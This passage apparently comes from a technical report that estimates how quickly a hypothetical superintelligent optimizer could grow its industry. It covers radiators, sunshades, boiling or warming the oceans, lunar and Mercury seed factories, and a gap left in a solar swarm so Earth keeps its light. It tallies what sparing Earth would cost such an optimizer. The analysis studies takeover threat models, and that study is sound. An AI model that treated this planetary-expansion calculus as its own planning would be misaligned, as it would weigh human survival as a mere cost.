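Turyshev puts the mass of a radiator at 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including supports and puncture protection. Larger radiators are more likely to be punctured. If a panel of a given size averages one puncture over its working life, it has a 37% chance of avoiding punctures altogether, but a panel ten times as large has a chance of less than one in 20,000. Designers therefore have to divide a large radiator into sections that they can seal off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

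*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a preliminary study, describes the lightest design, a five-kilogram radiator about two metres by three that sheds two kilowatts. Its mass per square metre, 0.8 kilograms, is less than half that of the lightest radiators in Turyshev's range. The table converts these estimates into kilograms per kilowatt.

| Radiator | Status | Kilograms per kilowatt |
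|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Flown | 77 |
| NASA carbon-composite panels | Tested on the ground | About 11 |
| Turyshev | Design range | 5 to 25 |
| Forethought, with its radiator equation corrected | Design estimate | 3 to 7 |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | Preliminary design | 2.5 |

The space station's radiators are heavy partly because they cool ammonia to about −40 °C. A computer wouldn't need coolant that cold, so the figure for an orbital industry is probably well below 77.

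Radiator weight affects how quickly such an industry can double, because the industry has to make radiators as well as solar panels. Suppose each kilogram of radiator takes as much electricity to make as smelting a kilogram of aluminium, about 55 megajoules, and that energy is what limits growth. Radiators weighing 5 kilograms per kilowatt would then add about two days to each doubling. At 25 kilograms they would add eleven days, and at the space station's 77 kilograms about five weeks. Over the nine doublings that might have to happen in space because of a heat ceiling on Earth, the total delay would be about three weeks, three months or ten months, respectively. Lighter radiators could save an optimizer more time than most methods of raising that ceiling.

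An orbital data centre might not need separate radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels, which would then also serve as radiators. A flat panel facing the Sun at Earth's distance settles at an average of about 58 °C if it absorbs and emits equally well. The chips don't change that average, because the electricity they turn into heat came from sunlight the panel had already absorbed. Some chips could just about work at that temperature, but spreading heat from a small, hot chip across a thin panel is still difficult to engineer.

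### Radiators on the ground

A radiator on the ground gives most of its heat to the air above it, because water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb infrared at most wavelengths. Clear air is fairly transparent only between about 8 and 13 micrometres. Costa and Shine calculated in *Outgoing longwave radiation due to directly transmitted surface emission* that, on global average, about 20 watts per square metre of infrared from Earth's surface reaches space directly, less than a tenth of everything Earth emits. Under clear skies it would be 66 watts per square metre.

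A surface at 15 °C emits about 390 watts of infrared per square metre. On average, about 5% of this escapes directly to space, rising to 17% under a clear sky. A hot radiator emits a similar share of its infrared in the band where the atmosphere is transparent. If an optimizer put all its radiators under permanently clear skies and 17% of their heat went straight to space, the ceiling would rise by a fifth, or about a quarter of a doubling.

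Researchers have measured much larger cooling powers than this suggests, because they use special materials and measure how fast a surface cools rather than how fast the planet does. *Beam-controlled spectral-selective architecture with planar polydimethylsiloxane/metal-films for all-day radiative cooling* (2018) describes a cooler in Buffalo, New York, that was sheltered from sunlight and averaged about 120 watts per square metre on a clear day. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Radiative cooling capacity on Earth*, modelled ideal coolers using hourly weather records from 1,986 stations. They found over 100 watts per square metre in the middle of the Sahara and the North American deserts in summer, but only about 30 in very humid air. Their model closely predicted the temperatures of real coolers in three Chinese cities, though this does not establish the cooling power at full industrial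 scale.

Suppose a desert surface could remove 100 watts per square metre from the planet. To offset the heat from another 10¹⁵ watts of industry, which is one more doubling, an optimizer would have to cover ten million square kilometres, slightly more than the Sahara. The next doubling would take twice that area. None of this land could hold solar panels, because they have to be dark.

Barber, Vansal and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar scale in *Impacts of radiative cooling paints for CO2 reduction and global warming mitigation*, starting from simulations of a house with a bright white roof in 16 American climate zones. They concluded that painting between 0.94% and 2.02% of Earth's surface could stop the present warming trend. The paint reflects 95.5% of sunlight, so much of the benefit comes from making Earth brighter. Their formula also assumes that all the infrared the roof emits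 towards open sky between 8 and 13 micrometres escapes to space. Costa and Shine's results suggest that clouds and water vapour would stop much of it, so the area needed in cloudy regions is probably larger.

A more ambitious design would run hot and emit only in the transparent band. At 350 kelvin, it could emit nearly 300 watts per square metre, and perhaps half of that would escape through an average clear sky. Industry could then release 2 × 10¹⁵ watts with only half of it warming the air, so the gain would again be one doubling of industrial heat output. The radiators would need nearly seven million square kilometres of desert, pipes to bring heat from factories elsewhere, and covers to keep the wind from carrying the heat away before it could be radiated.

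### Lifting heat above the air

Ming, de Richter and colleagues (2014), in *Fighting global warming by climate engineering*, examined several technologies for cooling Earth by increasing the infrared radiation it sends to space. The most direct approach would be to carry industrial heat above most of the atmosphere's water vapour and radiate it there. The radiator's underside would have to be reflective or insulated to avoid sending heat back to Earth.

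Such a radiator would have to cover about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Peru, to shed 10¹⁵ watts from its upper side at 350 kelvin. At 2 kilograms per square metre, it would weigh 2.6 billion tonnes. If steam carried the heat up and condensed at the top, about 440,000 tonnes would have to rise every second, around twice the flow of the Amazon. Lifting energy is not the obstacle, because raising a kilogram of steam 20 kilometres takes less than a tenth of the heat it carries, and turbines could recover some of the lifting energy from the falling water.

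All this would recover one doubling. To recover all nine, a radiator at the same temperature would have to be larger than Earth's surface, and it would leave the ground in darkness. Putting the machines into orbit, each with its own small radiator, avoids the pipes and towers. An optimizer able to hold billions of tonnes of equipment above the weather could probably also put its machines into orbit, so raised radiators look useful only for industries that have to stay on the ground.

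### Making room with a sunshade

A sunshade between Earth and the Sun could offset much more heat. Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so blocking 1% of it would offset 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of industrial heat, slightly more than the ceiling. The natural place for a shade is near the Lagrange point L1, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object orbit the Sun in step with Earth.

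Sunlight pushes on a shade, which sets a minimum for the shade's mass. The shade has to sit slightly closer to the Sun than L1, so that the Sun's extra pull balances this push. Very near L1 there is almost no extra pull, so only an extremely heavy shade would stay in place. Much closer to the Sun, the light pushes harder and the shade has to be larger to cast the same shadow. An ordinary shade can be lightest at about 2.36 million kilometres from Earth.

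Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Deflective Sunshades*, work through the numbers for a shade that blocks 1.7% of sunlight. A disc for this purpose would have a radius of about 1,430 kilometres. Its mass is

M = κ × 280 million tonnes

where κ measures how hard sunlight pushes on the shade. It equals 1 for a perfect mirror facing the Sun and about 0.17 for an ideal black disc that releases its heat from the back. The team, from the European Space Agency, proposes cones of very thin aluminium that turn sunlight aside just enough to miss Earth, which reduces the push.

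| Shade blocking 1.7% of sunlight | Mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Reflective disc | 258 million |
| Ideal black disc | 47 million |
| Aluminium cones | 42.5 million |
| Ideal transparent film that bends light | 0.55 million |

Marazzato and colleagues consider the materials realistic only for the reflective disc and the aluminium cones, and the cones would need film one micrometre thick. Borgue and Hein (2021) proposed the transparent film in *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation*. They estimated the mass of their whole system at about 620,000 tonnes and thought 100 to 1,000 launches a year could deploy it in a decade. Marazzato and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make such a film at that scale.

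István Szapudi has proposed another way to avoid the minimum weight, which is to tether a light shade to a counterweight nearer the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that this would reduce the weight by a factor of about a hundred, but the tether would have to be one to three million kilometres long.

Marazzato and colleagues use an older, simple climate model in which 1.7% less sunlight offsets about 2 °C of warming. Scaling from the warming caused by carbon dioxide, as we did for the heat ceiling, gives about 3 °C. In either case, the shade offsets about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, which roughly triples the ceiling and allows 1.6 more doublings on Earth. If each doubling takes two weeks longer in space than on Earth, that avoids a little over three weeks of delay.

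Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how early the optimizer starts. The aluminium cones would fill about 280,000 Starships. At two launches a second, which industry could fuel within the heat ceiling, they would reach low orbit in under two days. Moving them the rest of the way would take more propellant and probably weeks, since the James Webb Space Telescope took a month to travel 1.5 million kilometres. An optimizer that waited until it reached the ceiling would lose much of the time the shade could save. A larger shade would gain more, but its weight would rise in proportion to its area. Blocking 10% of sunlight with the same cones would take 250 million tonnes and recover 3.7 doublings.

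A 2% loss of light would probably reduce most plants' growth by less than 2%, because leaves in bright sun already receive more light than they can use. Plants in deep shade and plankton far below the surface would lose more growth. A 10% loss of light could seriously damage farms and forests, particularly where light already limits growth.

Rainfall is harder to predict. Climate models that dim the Sun to offset carbon dioxide generally show less rain, because less sunlight at the surface means less evaporation. Industrial heat could replace some of that rain if it warmed water or moist ground, but the extra rain would tend to fall near industry and downwind of it. Because the shade would dim the whole sunlit side of Earth by about the same percentage while the heat would be concentrated around factories, some regions could dry out and others flood even if the average temperature stayed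 the same.

Plants would fare better under a shade that blocked only infrared, which carries about half of the Sun's energy and contributes almost nothing to photosynthesis. In principle, such a shade could offset about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts of industrial heat. But spread over all land, that heat would average 400 watts per square metre, more than the land now absorbs from the Sun. People and forests would have to share the land with the machines, and the shade would not stop heat from building up locally around them.

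### The ocean as a heat store

*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives no figures for boiling the oceans as coolant. Earth has about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of seawater. Each kilogram takes about 0.4 megajoules to warm to 100 °C and another 2.3 megajoules to boil, so boiling all of it would absorb about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, as much as the Sun emits in ten seconds.

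If the ocean absorbed the same heat over one month, industry could run at an average of about 10²¹ watts. Earth's surface at 400 kelvin could radiate only 7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the ocean would allow about eleven more doublings. If an optimizer had to do those doublings in space instead, each would take two weeks longer, and it would lose another five months. The ocean would matter far less to an optimizer that had already gathered most of the Sun's output, which would lose only ten seconds of that output by giving the ocean up.

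Eleven doublings is an upper limit that would be hard to reach. It would require generating 10²¹ watts, several thousand times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Seawater holds enough fusion fuel, but the optimizer would need a vast fusion industry to use it. The machines would be a larger problem because, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh as much as a layer of rock several metres deep over the entire planet.

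The calculation also assumes that water keeps boiling at 100 °C, but the steam would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point. Steam from the whole ocean would press on the surface with about 260 times today's air pressure. Long before that, the boiling point would reach several hundred degrees, far too hot for ordinary chips. The water would still absorb a similar amount of heat in total, but much of it at temperatures too high for cooling computers.

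Steam from a boiling ocean would stay in the atmosphere and keep its heat on Earth until the planet radiated it away. A steam atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, the runaway greenhouse limit, so Earth would need about 750 years to lose the heat from boiling its ocean, even if collectors blocked all sunlight. Ejecting the steam into space would take about 63 megajoules per kilogram, over twenty times the heat it had absorbed.

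An optimizer that wanted to keep Earth alive could warm the ocean slightly instead of boiling it. Warming the whole ocean by 1 °C would absorb about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules, almost forty times as much heat as warming only the top 100 metres by the same amount. An industry that doubled every two weeks could grow to about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts before releasing that much heat, over eleven doublings above the ceiling, but it would then have to leave Earth or shut down. Boiling the ocean would allow about nine more doublings.

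The warmed ocean would expand, raising sea levels by roughly half a metre, and could release methane frozen in the seabed. To spread the heat evenly, pumps would have to move the entire ocean past the machines within a few weeks, or the machines would have to be spread throughout it. The machines would weigh about 30 trillion tonnes, again at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If the rock for them came from land, mining it would remove an average of eight centimetres from every continent, which would destroy much of the living world even without overheating it.

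## Building industry from the Moon, Mercury and asteroids

An optimizer that stops growing on Earth at the heat ceiling must do the rest of its growth on bodies with no factories, oceans or air. The delay equals the number of doublings it moves there times the extra time each one takes, so it depends heavily on how fast industry can grow from lunar soil, asteroids or Mercury's rock. Engineers have published designs for such industries since about 1980, with doubling times ranging from three months to two years.

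### Parts a seed factory can't make

A seed factory must contain, or be able to make, every machine its growth requires, including diggers, refineries, machine tools, robots and a power supply. Engineers call this ability *closure*. Each machine has parts that other machines must make, and those machines have parts of their own. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains that this chain ends as long as making each part requires, on average, less than one additional new part. Industry on Earth already makes all its own machines, though with human help.

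A seed factory can also grow without full closure if Earth keeps sending what it lacks. The NASA team called these imports "vitamin parts," meaning light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put the share that could be made locally at 90 to 96%. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimated 70% for a small spacecraft built with current or near-term technology, which would carry its microchips with it.

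Higher closure greatly reduces how much Earth has to send. Each tonne from Earth supports just over three tonnes of machinery at 70% closure, 25 tonnes at 96% and 100 tonnes at 99%. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the designer of one lunar factory, who was aiming for 99% closure by weight and planned to import control electronics, communication equipment, lubricants and the chemicals that make solar cells work.

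Earth could supply the last 1% of the machinery, the chips and other small parts, for a long time. Industry could fuel two Starship launches a second within the heat ceiling, which would land about 90 million tonnes on the Moon in two weeks. If that were 1% of the new machinery, off-world industry could add nine billion tonnes in the same period. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, this machinery would use about 10¹⁵ watts, as much as the ceiling allows on Earth. But Earth's factories would have to make 90 million tonnes of small parts in two weeks, far beyond their present output. An optimizer trying to expand quickly would probably need chip factories in space well before industry reached that scale.

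### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. Freitas and Merkle recount that the job would take less than 20 years with machines that could copy themselves, compared with 6,000 years without self-copying. NASA ran a ten-week study in summer 1980, and four of its participants formed a team to design a self-replicating lunar factory.

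Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-tonne seed factory for the Moon that would use about 1.7 megawatts. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to lay a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the site and bring soil to a chemical plant, which separates it into elements. A second section makes the elements into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. Unpacking and setup take a year, and the factory then makes its own weight in new machinery every year.

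The team wrote that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". Those are working years, and the team's growth table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. The figure also assumes that all existing machines work together on each new copy, which doubles output about every 17 months. If each factory builds only its own copy, output doubles every two calendar years and reaches about 51,000 tonnes a year after 20 calendar years.

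A power source that runs through the night could nearly halve this. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* proposes nuclear fission for that reason, with fuel from lunar minerals. By NASA's figures, though, the dark lunar plains contain 0.8 parts per million of uranium, so producing a tonne would mean digging up at least 1.2 million tonnes of soil.

Using rare elements greatly increases the amount of soil a lunar factory would have to process. The NASA team calculated that a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The team's own design, which uses only 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. Either factory could get more than 90% of its material from no more than 14 kilograms of soil, and nearly all the remaining digging is for the last few per cent. A fast-growing lunar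 industry would therefore use simple machines made from common elements. In slides published by NASA, Ellery counts ten basic materials that could together perform every function of a robotic spacecraft, with a few chemicals such as salt coming from Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that with material from asteroids, nothing would have to come from Earth.

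NASA's new leadership decided not to fund the lunar factory. Nobody had built a self-replicating factory of any kind when *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) reviewed the field.

### Smaller and faster designs

The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) reports a workshop design for a lighter factory that would grow much faster. The 37-tonne lunar installation would copy itself in 90 days. In that time, its six-tonne chemical plant would process 60 tonnes of soil to yield 8 tonnes of aluminium, 3 of iron, 12 of silicon and 24 of oxygen. The installation would have to make 33 tonnes of finished products, but the metals and silicon total only 23 tonnes. The other ten would have to come from something else, perhaps glass or slag.

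*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) looks for the least equipment Earth would have to send. In its plan, the first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It makes cruder machines from poor alloys. These are two and a half times as heavy, and they make better ones. After about six generations of two years each, the industry makes everything it needs. Earth supplies complete electronics at first, then only chips, until the fifth generation makes chips on the Moon. At full speed, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery with 100,000 robots. A slower version needs 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots.

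Once the industry is independent, the team expects it to triple every year, or double every seven to eight months. In their model, this pace depends heavily on how quickly machines can shape parts. A 300-kilogram printer that deposits 0.1 kilograms an hour must run continuously for over four months to produce its own weight. Factory machines on Earth produce their own weight far faster. Shubov gives a time of two days for machines that make steel pipe or roll steel plate, and estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole path from raw metal to finished machine.

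The table shows how these doubling times would affect an optimizer that had to complete nine doublings in space. It compares them with an industry on Earth that doubles every two weeks, as Binder's solar system might, and one that doubles every six months using the best existing methods.

| Lunar design | Landed from Earth | Doubling time | Delay if Earth industry doubles in 2 weeks | Delay if it doubles in 6 months |
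|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1980 study | 100 tonnes | 17 months to 2 years | 12 to 18 years | 8 to 14 years |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes | 7 to 8 months | About 5 years | About 14 months |
| 1980 workshop | 37 tonnes | 90 days | About 2 years | None |

None of these designs supports a delay of a month if industry on Earth can double in two weeks. But the comparison is uneven, because the designs are older and were made for human space agencies, while the Earth figure is for the fastest industry anyone has proposed. Metzger and colleagues kept their first machines small because launches were expensive, and spread the work over two decades partly to let robots learn to work alone. Borgue and Hein considered AI too primitive to run a large self-copying factory. An optimizer would already have AI that could run one, and could send a complete chip factory if that saved time.

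A lack of sunlight would not slow growth either. Binder's solar film receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre on Earth, while a panel that follows the Sun on the Moon would receive about 680, averaged over day and night. If lunar factories could make the film with the same amount of energy as on Earth, it would generate that much energy in less than a third of the time. They would probably need more energy, because they would have to refine poorer rock, and they would also need radiators and energy storage for the night. An extra few days to a few weeks per doubling therefore looks physically possible, but nobody has designed a lunar industry that achieves it.

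### What each world offers

The next table compares the main sources of material. Escape energy is the minimum energy needed to launch a kilogram free of the body's gravity, and travel times assume ordinary coasting orbits from Earth.

| Source | Mass, kg | Escape energy per kg | Sunlight, watts per m² | Travel time | Useful elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 63 MJ | 1,361 above the air | None | All, many in rich ores |
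| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 3 MJ | 1,361 | 3 to 5 days | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium; some polar ice |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 MJ | About 9,100 | 3 to 4 months | Magnesium, aluminium, sodium, iron, sulphur, graphite; some polar ice |
| Asteroid belt | About 2.4 × 10²¹ | Under 0.2 MJ | About 190 | 15 months or more | Nickel-iron, carbon, water, silicates |

The Moon is the obvious place to start, because replacement parts can arrive from Earth within days and a signal makes the round trip in about two and a half seconds. Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight, but it is hard to reach because a spacecraft gains a lot of speed as it falls towards the Sun and then has to slow down. NASA's MESSENGER probe took over six years to enter orbit there because it used planetary flybys to save fuel.

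Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome and plenty of carbon and water. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a seed, light enough to launch on a single rocket, that builds thousands of spider-like robots and turns a large asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years. But sunlight in the belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so a solar panel there takes fifty times as long to generate the energy used to make it. Getting there also takes a lot of propellant. Metzger and colleagues would send 72 tonnes of machinery from the Moon to the belt in six ships, which would burn about 1,400 tonnes of it.

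Earth's greatest advantage, apart from its existing factories, is that natural processes have already concentrated much of its material. Hot water moving through rock deposited copper and other metals as ores, and living things left thick beds of coal and limestone. The Moon has had no comparable processes. Its dark plains contain about 14 parts per million of copper, so extracting a tonne would take some 70,000 tonnes of soil, compared with a few hundred tonnes of ore at a typical mine on Earth. A tonne of carbon would take nearly 10,000 tonnes of lunar soil.

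Metzger and colleagues point out that ice at the lunar poles contains carbon and nitrogen as well as water, which would give the Moon every element that industry needs. Shubov cites estimates of 430 to 660 million tonnes of this ice, which is plenty for an industry of a million tonnes but very little for one of ten billion tonnes. Mercury has at least nine billion tonnes of ice, and graphite makes up 1 to 3% of its soil.

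Industry on Earth also uses water to dissolve and wash materials, and oceans to ship ore cheaply. A lunar factory has to recycle its fluids, and the recycling equipment, like the radiators, adds to the mass the factory must build to copy itself.

### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known construction schedule for a collector swarm, from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), uses no matter from Earth. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and ends with the whole planet dismantled.

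Their assumptions determine how the first array grows. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it receives about 9 gigawatts and converts a third of this into 3 gigawatts of usable power. A tenth of that runs electromagnetic launchers, and the rest goes into breaking up and processing rock or is lost. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, the launchers throw about 34 kilograms of rock into space every second. Half of this rock is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Factories take five years to make the collectors and put them in the right orbit.

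In those five years, the first square kilometre launches enough material for about 680 more. The new collectors then beam their energy back to Mercury, where it powers more launchers. Power rises in five-year steps at first, then gradually shifts to smooth exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. By the same assumptions, the last collectors would start work about five years later.

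The swarm doubles much faster than its five-year cycle, which is sometimes mistaken for the doubling time. Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere at Mercury's distance takes about 55 doublings, at roughly eight months each. The five-year wait still limits the pace. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes only about 5.5 megajoules, averaged over the whole planet, so a working collector can launch the rock for its own replacement in under two days, but the replacement takes five years to start working.

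Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious figure, since Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days. The growth equation for waiting times in Binder's economy also gives the effect of shorter waits.

| Wait from launch to working collector | Doubling time | From 1 km² of panels to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | 9 weeks | 9 to 10 years |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | A little over 3 years |
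| 1 month | 10 days | 18 months |

The other assumptions matter less. Doubling the power supplied to the launchers would shorten the 36 years by only about a tenth. An industry on Earth could help by sending a larger seed. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels instead of one would remove ten of the 55 doublings, which would save over six years with a five-year wait but only about seven months with a three-month wait.

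### The heat of taking a planet apart

Heat would limit industry on Mercury too. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the disassembly schedule, objects that the planet would receive a large part of the Sun's output towards the end. If the Sun's entire output reached Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, which is far above the temperature at which launchers would melt.

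Mercury can be dismantled only as fast as it can radiate the heat released by the work. If lifting the rock releases as much heat as the energy it takes, a more favorable assumption than Armstrong and Sandberg's own, dismantling the planet would take about 840 years with its surface at 2,000 kelvin, about where its rocks melt. At 4,000 kelvin, near the highest melting point of any known material, it would take about 53 years. By the post's estimate, this limit would start to slow the work around two decades into the schedule.

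A much lighter swarm would largely avoid the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are heavy because the two divided half of Mercury's mass by the area to be covered, but they expected real collectors to be thin films on light struts. Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about 8 grams per square metre, 500 times less than their figure. A full sphere of this film would weigh about 0.1% as much as Mercury. Launching twice that weight in rock, to allow for waste, would take under three years with the surface at 2,000 kelvin. The struts, mirrors and power stations would add to this. The blog post also suggests mining asteroids once Mercury gets too hot, since many small bodies shed heat more easily than one large one. The asteroid belt has about seven times the mass of the film.

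Heat could therefore stretch a fast schedule by some years, but this affects an optimizer equally whether or not it spares Earth. (Earth would still go dark unless the swarm left room for its sunlight.)

### Why Earth would come last

Taking Earth itself apart is a far bigger job. The energy needed to pull a uniform ball of mass M and radius R completely apart against its own gravity is

E = 3GM²/5R

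where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For Earth this comes to about 2.2 × 10³² joules, and Earth's dense core makes the true figure roughly a tenth higher. The Sun emits that much in nearly a week. Mercury's binding energy, 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, is equal to about 79 minutes of sunlight from the whole Sun.

An optimizer therefore couldn't dismantle Earth in any reasonable time until it had a large part of a collector swarm, so Earth's deep rock can't help it build one. Heat would slow the work further. If lifting the rock produced as much waste heat as the energy needed to lift it, Earth would take about 15,000 years to radiate that heat away with its surface at 2,000 kelvin. If the launchers wasted only a tenth of their energy, it would still take about 1,700 years.

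Machines can mine Earth's crust from the first day, but lifting a kilogram of it takes seven times as much energy as lifting one from Mercury and over twenty times as much as lifting one from the Moon. Earth's rock is useful early on for machines that stay on Earth and for light, complicated parts that are worth launching. An optimizer would get most of the material for a swarm elsewhere, even if nobody lived on Earth.

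### Starting off-world early

If off-world industry doubles every four weeks, each doubling it completes before Earth reaches its heat ceiling shortens the delay by four weeks, because it leaves one fewer to do afterwards.

Starting industry on the Moon early works only if that industry becomes large compared with what Earth could ship later. At its ceiling, Earth's industry might weigh ten billion tonnes, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Sending 1% of it to the Moon would deliver 100 million tonnes, and a 100-tonne seed would have to double 20 times to match that. If industry on Earth doubled every two weeks, it would reach the ceiling in about eleven weeks, and the seed would have time for fewer than three doublings. The seed would be useful mainly as a trial. Faults in the first lunar factory could take months to find and fix, and it is better to do that while Earth's industry is still growing.

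Slower growth on Earth gives an early lunar industry more time to expand. If industry on Earth doubled every year, it would take nearly six years to reach the ceiling. In that time, a lunar industry that tripled every year, as Metzger and colleagues expect, would grow from a million tonnes landed at the beginning to nearly 500 million, several times as much as the later shipment. An optimizer that ignored the ceiling would have good reason to send the same million tonnes as one that respected it. The more industry both had in space, the less the extra growth on Earth would matter.

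Even people could afford to start building space industry on a small scale. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a lunar outpost and the development of the first industrial hardware would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

### Launches, heat and exhaust

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne near the lunar poles requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. The table uses that ratio and a Starship that carries 150 tonnes to orbit and burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch.

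| Landed on the Moon | Launches | Heat from the fuel, as time at present human energy use | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 3 | 8 seconds | 8,000 tonnes |
| 1 million tonnes | 27,000 | 19 hours | 70 million tonnes |
| 100 million tonnes | 2.7 million | 11 weeks | 7 billion tonnes |

Flying each Starship to the lunar surface could require several times as many launches, because each ship would need many tanker flights to refuel. Even so, launching a 100-tonne seed would do no noticeable harm. Launching a million tonnes would add about 0.2% to a year's carbon dioxide emissions.

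Landing 100 million tonnes would be much more damaging, mainly because rockets would release some of their exhaust into the stratosphere. Burning the methane would produce about six billion tonnes of water vapour, while the stratosphere holds only about 1.5 billion. If a quarter of the exhaust stayed there, it would double the stratosphere's water content, which would warm the surface and damage the ozone layer. Soot from the engines and nitrogen oxides from returning rockets would add to the harm.

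Electric launchers could avoid most of the exhaust. Shubov describes a proposed star tram that would accelerate 40-tonne vehicles through a vacuum tube about 130 kilometres long and could launch 150,000 tonnes a year. Its acceleration, 30 times that of gravity, would suit metal and fuel better than delicate machines. To land 100 million tonnes on the Moon within a year, an optimizer would need over 2,600 star trams. The optimizer could instead land one million tonnes by rocket and have lunar factories make the rest. That would take about seven more doublings, or six months at four weeks each.

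## Keeping Earth lit and cool among solar collectors

To keep Earth lit, a swarm of solar collectors would need a hole much larger than Earth's share of the Sun's light, and the collectors' heat could make Earth unlivable even with the hole open. Earth's share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which over a year equals what the Sun emits in 14 milliseconds. Giving up only that share would be a very small sacrifice, which Yudkowsky compares to $77 of a billionaire's fortune. In his essay on sunlight, he describes the request as a hole in the swarm that lets through some light before collectors turn it into infrared.

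An optimizer could keep sunlight reaching Earth in two ways. With a *moving gap*, collectors move aside whenever they would come between Earth and the Sun. With an *empty band*, they stay out of the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the moving gap would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm and the empty band about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The band is larger because it has to cover every position Earth occupies during the year.

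### The Sun is not a point

The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its disc. The sunlight corridor is therefore a cone, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. The calculation of its size and cost here is this report's own. At a distance r from the Sun, the radius of the corridor is

ρ = R(1 − r/D) + E(r/D)

where R is the Sun's radius (696,000 km), E is Earth's radius (6,378 km) and D is the distance between them (150 million km). At Mercury's average distance, 58 million km, this gives about 430,000 km, larger than the distance from Earth to the Moon. A moving gap of that radius takes up (ρ/r)²/4 of a sphere around the Sun, and an empty band takes up ρ/r.

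| Distance from the Sun, as a share of Earth's | Radius of corridor | Moving gap | Empty band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 430,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| 0.7 (just inside Venus's orbit) | 213,000 km | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 75,000 km | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06% |
| 0.99 | 13,000 km | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009% |

For a swarm at Mercury's distance, the moving gap needs about 30,000 times the area it would need if the Sun were a point, and the empty band must be over 170 times as wide. A gap sized for a point-like Sun would be about 5,000 km wide, and an observer on Earth would see only one part in 30,000 of the Sun's disc through it. Noon would be brighter than moonlight but far too dim for plants. A band sized the same way would let in more light, but still less than 1% of normal sunlight.

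According to one answer in the LessWrong discussion *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, a belt at Mercury's distance would have to be only 0.8 million km wide to hide the whole Sun from Earth, close to the corridor's width of 0.86 million km. If an optimizer's first collectors formed a dense belt in the plane of Earth's orbit, Earth would lose its sunlight when the swarm covered only 0.7% of the sphere, about seven doublings before it was complete. The same belt in the plane of Mercury's orbit, which is tilted seven degrees from Earth's, would shade Earth for only a week or two, twice a year.

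Making an empty band about 3% wider would also keep the Moon lit, since the Moon stays close to the plane of Earth's orbit. Many corals and other sea animals time their spawning by moonlight. A moving gap would have to be larger to include the Moon, or there would have to be a second gap for it.

Most of the light that passes through the corridor misses Earth, so collectors farther out can use it. A second layer at 0.7 of Earth's distance from the Sun, with its own narrower band left empty, could recover nearly three-quarters of the light that the first layer, at Mercury's distance, lets through. It would need about 3.5% as much collector area as the first layer. More layers nearer Earth's orbit, or just beyond it, could recover nearly all the rest, but they would need more area per watt.

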